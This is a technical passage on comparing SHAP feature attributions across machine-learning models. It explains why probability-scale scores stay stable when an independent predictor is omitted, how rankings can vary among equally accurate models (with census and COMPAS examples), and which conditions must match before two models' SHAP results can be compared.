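### Why probabilities fare better

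For an example we can work out exactly, let X and Z be independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the true log odds be X + 2Z. The omitted term, 2Z, again has a standard deviation of 2.

When X is +1, the probability is 0.953 or 0.269, depending on Z, and averages 0.611. When X is −1, the probability is 0.731 or 0.047 and averages 0.389. A correct model that uses only X predicts these averages, whose log odds are +0.45 and −0.45. The table shows the mean absolute SHAP value of X.

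| Output explained | Model with X only | Model with X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Probability | 0.111 | 0.111 |

Adding Z to the model more than doubles X's log-odds score but doesn't change its probability score. With independent features and correct models, learning X first changes the expected probability by the same amount in both models, and learning X after Z changes it by that same amount on average. The SHAP value of X in the larger model, averaged over Z, therefore equals its SHAP value in the smaller one. Mean absolute SHAP is then also equal, unless the sign of the SHAP value for a given X depends on Z, which makes the larger model's score higher.

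Mood found the same pattern with normally distributed predictors. Adding the omitted predictor raised the coefficient from 0.626 to 1.005 but barely changed the average effect on the probability, from 0.143 to 0.142.

This stability does not hold if the omitted predictor is correlated with X, because the smaller model then attributes some of that predictor's effect to X on either scale. Probability scores also depend on how common the outcome is. When Mood lowered the outcome rate from 50% to 14%, the coefficient in the full model stayed at 1.00 but the average effect on the probability fell from 0.142 to 0.078. Mood classes average effects as comparable between groups, which is right for someone counting cases, but they can mislead someone asking whether the underlying relationship has changed.

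An analyst who needs log odds can partly correct for the shrinkage by dividing each model's scores by

√( variance of the raw scores + 3.29 )

This correction adds variances, although Mood describes it as adding two standard deviations. In the simulated data, the correction changes the coefficients from 0.626 and 1.005 to about 0.33 and 0.35. It works only for models of the same outcome in the same sample, because the difference in unobserved variation between samples is unknown. Across samples, if every bar in one chart is longer than its counterpart in the other by a similar factor, that is a rough sign that the scales differ, although all the effects could really be stronger.

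### Orderings that all good models support

Even when all these conditions hold, two equally accurate models can rank features differently. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023) propose keeping a statement about features only if it holds for every sufficiently accurate model.

One example uses five neural networks trained on the same 1,000 artificial cases. The true function treats features 1 and 2 symmetrically, gives feature 3 a smaller role and ignores feature 4. The networks' typical errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, which is small compared with the outcome's standard deviation of 4.91. For one prediction in which all four features had the same value, every network gave features 1 and 2 larger SHAP values than feature 3. Averaging the networks gave SHAP values of 4.65 for feature 2 and 3.90 for feature 1. The true function doesn't support ranking feature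 2 above feature 1, and the one network that reversed that order had the second-lowest error.

In a larger test, Laberge and colleagues used census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. They trained 1,000 decision trees and considered every random forest that combines at least 798 of them. There are too many such forests to list, but SHAP values are linear, so the smallest possible value for a feature is the average of its 798 smallest values across the trees. All these forests have an error rate of at most 17%, about three percentage points above the best.

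Of the conclusions that could be drawn from a single model about the signs and order of SHAP values, 54% held across all the forests. For one high earner, years of education ranked first and being married ranked second in every forest. The order of age, occupation and working hours varied between forests, but an averaged ranking would have listed them third, fourth and fifth without showing that variation.

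The sign of an attribution can change between models just as easily. Laberge and colleagues also modelled COMPAS scores, which American courts use to predict reoffending, and compared a young Black defendant with an older white one. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the Black defendant's higher score. Race had the opposite sign in some models whose penalised training loss was up to 2% higher, but age had the largest effect in every model within that limit. The attributions came from integrated gradients, and the models imitated COMPAS using only seven features, so these results don't establish what COMPAS itself does.

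If every model must agree, one exception among 1,000 is enough to rule out an ordering. A majority vote would be less strict, but it can produce a cycle. If three models rank the features ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. It is harder to decide how much extra error a "good" model may have, and Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear rule for this.

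SHAP values order features for a single prediction. For a global ranking, an analyst can retrain the model several times, compute mean absolute SHAP on the same rows and background each time, and report only the orderings that hold in every run. Computing SHAP values for the models' average output instead can hide disagreement, because a feature that raises the output in one model and lowers it in another may score zero.

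### Which comparisons need which conditions

The table lists what must match before a difference between two models' SHAP results can be attributed to the models. "In probability" means that calibration matters for SHAP values in probability, but not for those in log odds if the miscalibration only multiplies the log odds or adds a constant to them. For multi-class networks, "same unit" also means removing the part of the raw scores that all classes share.

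| Comparison | Same unit | Same background and value function | Same explained rows | Both calibrated | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | Yes | Yes | Yes | In probability | An order that survives retraining |
| Shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | In probability | The same set of features |
| Sizes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In log odds, equally informative predictors |
| Sign of one SHAP value | Yes | Yes | Yes | In probability | A sign that survives retraining |
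| Direction of a steady effect | No | No | No | No | For each model, the same rows as background and explained rows |
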